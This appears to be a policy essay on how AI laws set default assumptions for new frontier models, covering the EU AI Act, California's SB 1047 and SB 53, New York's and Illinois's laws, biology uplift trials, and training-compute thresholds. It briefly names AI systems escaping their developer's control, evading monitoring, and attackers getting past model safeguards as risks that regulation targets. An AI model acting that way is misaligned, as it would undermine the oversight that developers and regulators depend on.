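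The largest trial, whose results surprised forecasters, was Active Site's randomised eight-week test of practical work. Novices with the AI models of mid-2025 completed the main tasks no more often than novices without them, but did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

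These models belonged to the same generation as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the trial is directly relevant to the 2025 ratings. It suggests that the companies assumed the models were more dangerous than they were when used by an average novice, but it doesn't prove the ratings wrong. With only four successes in the AI group, the true success rate could have been as high as about 13%, twice the 6.6% in the group without AI. An attacker might also be more capable or more persistent than the average volunteer, or have longer than eight weeks.

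Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such trials to relax a rating. The Active Site results came out in early 2026, when both companies had already released more capable models. A model may be out of date before its laboratory trial ends, so a departure standard that requires a trial for each new model would in practice make the worst-case default permanent. Officials could instead accept quicker written tests if earlier trials had shown how well written results predict laboratory success, but so far the two have given quite different impressions.

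### Whether cautious assumptions add up

Critics can point out that worst-case ratings rest on several cautious assumptions. Testers switch off the safeguards, use expert instructions and often treat a good written answer as equivalent to success in the laboratory. An estimate that also includes the assumptions that the attacker obtains the materials and escapes detection compounds caution in the way that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised at the EPA.

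Assuming the worst case at every stage can greatly overstate risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, a 30% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of then causing mass harm. The chance of all four is 0.06%. An analyst who assumed success at every stage would overstate the risk by a factor of more than 1,600.

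But a rating of "High" is a decision to add safeguards, not an estimate of that probability, and it can be right even when harm is very unlikely. If an attack would cost $100 billion, a 0.06% chance of one is an expected loss of $60 million. That would justify filters costing $20 million if they removed half the risk, but not blocking $1 billion worth of medical research. The objection is therefore strong against treating a capability rating as a forecast of disaster or using it to support very costly restrictions, but weak against inexpensive safeguards.

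Multiplying the four chances can also understate the danger, because the chances may not be independent. A well-funded group with trained biologists would do better at every stage than a lone amateur. If one attacker in a hundred had a 60% chance at each stage, that attacker would have a 13% chance of completing all four, and such attackers would account for most of the total risk. Some assumptions in testing are also not cautious, because testers have limited time and may miss a technique that attackers discover after release.

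Officials could see how cautious a rating is if developers published separate results for what the model can do without safeguards, how often attackers get past those safeguards, and how much the model helps people in a real laboratory. They could then revise one result when new evidence arrived without changing the others. The laboratory result is currently the hardest to obtain, and nobody has one for the newest models.

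## The assumptions written into AI laws

A developer can keep its test results private unless a law makes it publish them. The European Union and three American states have passed such laws for the most advanced models. Each law also sets a default for what a company may do with a new model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Lawmakers had to decide what evidence would change that default and who must produce it.

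### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one default for particular uses of AI and nearly the opposite one for the most powerful models. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict requirements on others, such as deciding university admissions. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that uses outside those categories face light rules or none. The law therefore initially treats a use that nobody thought to list as nearly harmless, as EPA often did with untested chemicals. Fry objects that nobody can calculate the likelihood or severity of harm from some AI technologies, so there is no sound basis for ranking them by risk.

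The Act has a category called *systemic risk* for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The risk must be specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread through the products that others build on the model. Because the definition compares models with each other and sets no fixed level of danger, a model could drop out of the category when a competitor releases a stronger one, even if its own capabilities haven't changed.

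Comparing capabilities is slow, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train is presumed to belong in the category. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will.

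The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company seek an exception by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The company carries the burden of persuasion, as a chemical company did at the EPA, so the classification stands if the Commission is not convinced. Guidelines from July 2025 tie the argument to what the model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

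For models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Commission has to justify placing a model in the category. It can still do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The company may ask it to reconsider six months after the decision, but only with new and detailed reasons.

A developer can still sell a model with systemic risk but must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because a mistaken presumption adds some testing and paperwork but doesn't take the product off the market, a cautious starting point is easier to defend.

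The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that EU amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. The amendments did not change the 10^25 presumption.

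### Choosing scenarios under the Code of Practice

The Act does not say in detail how a company should assess a systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, offers one way to comply. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Companies that sign the Code must therefore consider where research and adoption are heading as well as what has already happened.

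Companies must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, using evidence such as past incidents and near misses. For each risk, they then write "appropriate" scenarios, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail.

British emergency planners used a minimum probability to decide which disasters to consider. The Code sets no minimum, so one company could plan for an attack that kills fifty people and another for an engineered pandemic, and both could call their scenarios appropriate. This flexibility lets companies use what they know about their own models but makes their conclusions hard to compare.

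Companies must next estimate the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words. An estimate of "unlikely" satisfies the Code, though one reader may take it to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000.

The Code is stricter about what counts as an acceptable risk. A company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, for safeguards that people get around, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. To take invented figures, if users have later scored up to a third higher than the company's testers did, and the limit on some test is 60%, the company should treat a result of 45% as having reached the limit.

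The Code gives no figure for the margin, so each company picks its own and defends it in writing. Toxicologists use a hundredfold factor, which at least lets an outsider see whether a company has applied it.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, or add protections, and then assess it again. The research centre CSET notes that the cycle repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions amount to a departure standard that the company writes for itself. The AI Office reads the report, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

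### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to assess such a model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

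Even SB 1047 would not have required a licence. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state's attorney general could have sued if that judgement was unreasonable. But the bill would have made some releases illegal even if the developer had described the danger openly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

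Newsom said he did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Later figures on training support his first objection to SB 1047. That objection is a reason to cover more models, though, and his veto meant that the bill covered none.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise the state. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should rely on developers' expertise because they know their models best, but it should also require them to disclose what they know and let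 outsiders check it.

The group drew on the histories of tobacco, oil and the internet. Tobacco companies had evidence that smoking caused cancer but publicly denied it for decades. Oil companies cast doubt on climate science while their own scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately. In both cases, the group argued, earlier disclosure and independent checks could have reduced the harm. Early decisions can also have lasting effects. The internet's first designers gave security little weight, and later engineers had to work around what they had built.

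The first two cases fit some AI risks better than others. Disclosure helps when a company has found a danger and wants to keep it quiet. It helps much less when the company hasn't found the danger, as with the laboratory biologists who did not know how their altered bacteria would behave. The useful part of the recommendation is then verification, because outside testers may try things the developer did not.

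The group also wanted people to report accidents and near misses to the government, and employees who report dangers to be protected. It considered training compute the most attractive of the simple measures based on cost, but advised combining it with other measures and replacing it if it stopped working. It responded to the evidence dilemma mainly by calling for more evidence, and did not specify what a developer should do if that evidence looked bad.

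### What three states now require

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, follows much of this advice. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

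SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
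- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

These are tail outcomes, and the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds that cost $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would count.

SB 53 does not stop a developer from releasing a model with such a risk. The developer must describe the risk and follow its own published framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the law's heavier duties. SB 53 goes a little further than the American rules on environmental impact statements, because the state can fine a company that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model and then breaks the promise, although a company can avoid that fine by promising less.

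New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done, but the final law does not include that ban.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The audits add some of the verification that the California group wanted, but they are infrequent compared with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart, so several models could be released and replaced between audits. Audits are better suited to checking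 whether a company follows its procedures than to deciding whether the next model is safe.

A leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic used the same thresholds. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to revise the draft. How cautious such a rule is depends less on the figures than on who must prove the threat, because officials who had to prove it for a model with no record would seldom succeed in time.

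### Banning superintelligence and permitting by default

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. The bill is close to a worst-case default with no standard for departing from it, because good test results would not exempt an outlawed system. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal.

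In the earlier example with three options, a ban was the best choice only if severe harm was more than 57% likely. That result assumed safeguards would limit the loss to $60 billion. If safeguards would fail completely against a superintelligent system, staged access would lose as much as open release, and the ban would be best above about 9%. If the loss were also a hundred times larger, at $100 trillion, the ban would be best above 0.1%. Supporters of the bill therefore need to believe that no safeguard would hold, but not that disaster is likely. That belief is more plausible for a system far more capable than its overseers than for a model that is good at biology questions, which is why the precursor list matters so much.

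The policy analyst Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. He argues that new technologies should generally be "permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm. He warns that a government that bases policy on worst cases will prevent the best cases from happening, and he thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and people's ability to adapt.

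Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s American policymakers mostly let companies launch online services without asking permission, and the country came to dominate the industry. The California group used the same history to show that early neglect of security was hard to repair. Both accounts are right. The internet's benefits were enormous, and people could fix its faults afterwards because they did not destroy anything irreplaceable. Permission by default works well for such technologies, but badly when society cannot recover from the first serious failure.

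The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2024 that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that this would invalidate a large share of existing law. Radiation limits are an example, since reasonable scientists dispute the linear model behind them. A milder version of the principle, requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome restrictions, would not rule out the state laws but would still count against the ban.

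### The White House Accord

Federal policy relies on promises. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord concerns AI in general, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

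The auditors will thus start work a month before they have standards to audit against. That is a small problem if the standards arrive on time. A larger problem is that the commitments are voluntary, so a company that disliked an auditor's findings could leave the Accord. Companies can still sell a new model, as they can under the state laws, and the Accord mainly adds people whose job is to look for reasons not to sell it.

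| Law or proposal | Starting position for a new model | What could change it | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Systemic risk, but sale allowed if the developer manages the risk | Proof that the model is an exception | The developer |
| EU AI Act, below 10^25 operations | No systemic risk | A decision by the Commission | The Commission, or its scientific panel |
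| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Release allowed, with disclosure | Mainly the developer's own framework | The developer, plus auditors in Illinois |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release allowed unless the risk is unreasonable | An assessment showing serious danger | The developer, then the state in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Illegal if it is superintelligent or has precursor traits | A change in the law | Whoever wants the law changed |
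| Permission by default | Release allowed | A compelling case that serious harm will follow | Critics or the government |
| White House Accord | Release allowed | The company's own decision | Safety teams and auditors |

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Most of these laws use training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, to decide which models deserve attention. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations and about 12 days to reach one of 10^25. When lawmakers chose these thresholds, more compute usually meant a more capable model, and a more capable model could do more damage.

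In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his explanation that better training methods have let models improve faster than compute alone would suggest. This weakens the first link, between compute and capability, and means California's threshold can miss the models lawmakers had in mind.

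Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's claim covers only "most" of this year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the company's very largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26. If so, the threshold would cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss those just behind them, some of which were at the frontier when they came out.

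A fixed compute threshold gets worse over time, both by missing capable models and by covering ordinary ones. Suppose, using an invented rate, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, too few to meet California's threshold. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies train ordinary models above the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

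The obvious fix is to change the threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The European drafters wanted the Commission to consider updating its threshold and to make it easier for companies to contest the presumption. Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that American rules for large developers start at 10^25. David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, objected that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue condition like California's $500 million would address much of his objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

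OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another repair, which is to base limits partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that a later stage, in which the model learns by trial and error, can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to do more of this later training, which has its own safety problems. Kaplan would instead combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it does.

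Such tests measure the danger more directly, but they are expensive and can't be run until a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so officials can get an early warning. Compute is also easy to calculate and does not depend on how hard the testers try. The recitals to the EU Act, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, therefore describe 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that officials should adjust as technology changes and supplement with measures of capability.

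Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, that 10 are dangerous, and that a thorough test costs $2 million per model (all figures are invented). Testing every model would cost $2 billion. If a compute threshold selects 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, testing those would cost $100 million, and officials would need another way to find the remaining 2. If training methods improve and the 50 selected models include only 3 of the dangerous ones, testing would still cost $100 million, but 7 dangerous models would go untested.

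The European Commission can also put a model below the compute threshold into the systemic-risk category. SB 53 has no equivalent for individual models, although a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Until the legislature acts on those recommendations, the law's duties don't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities.
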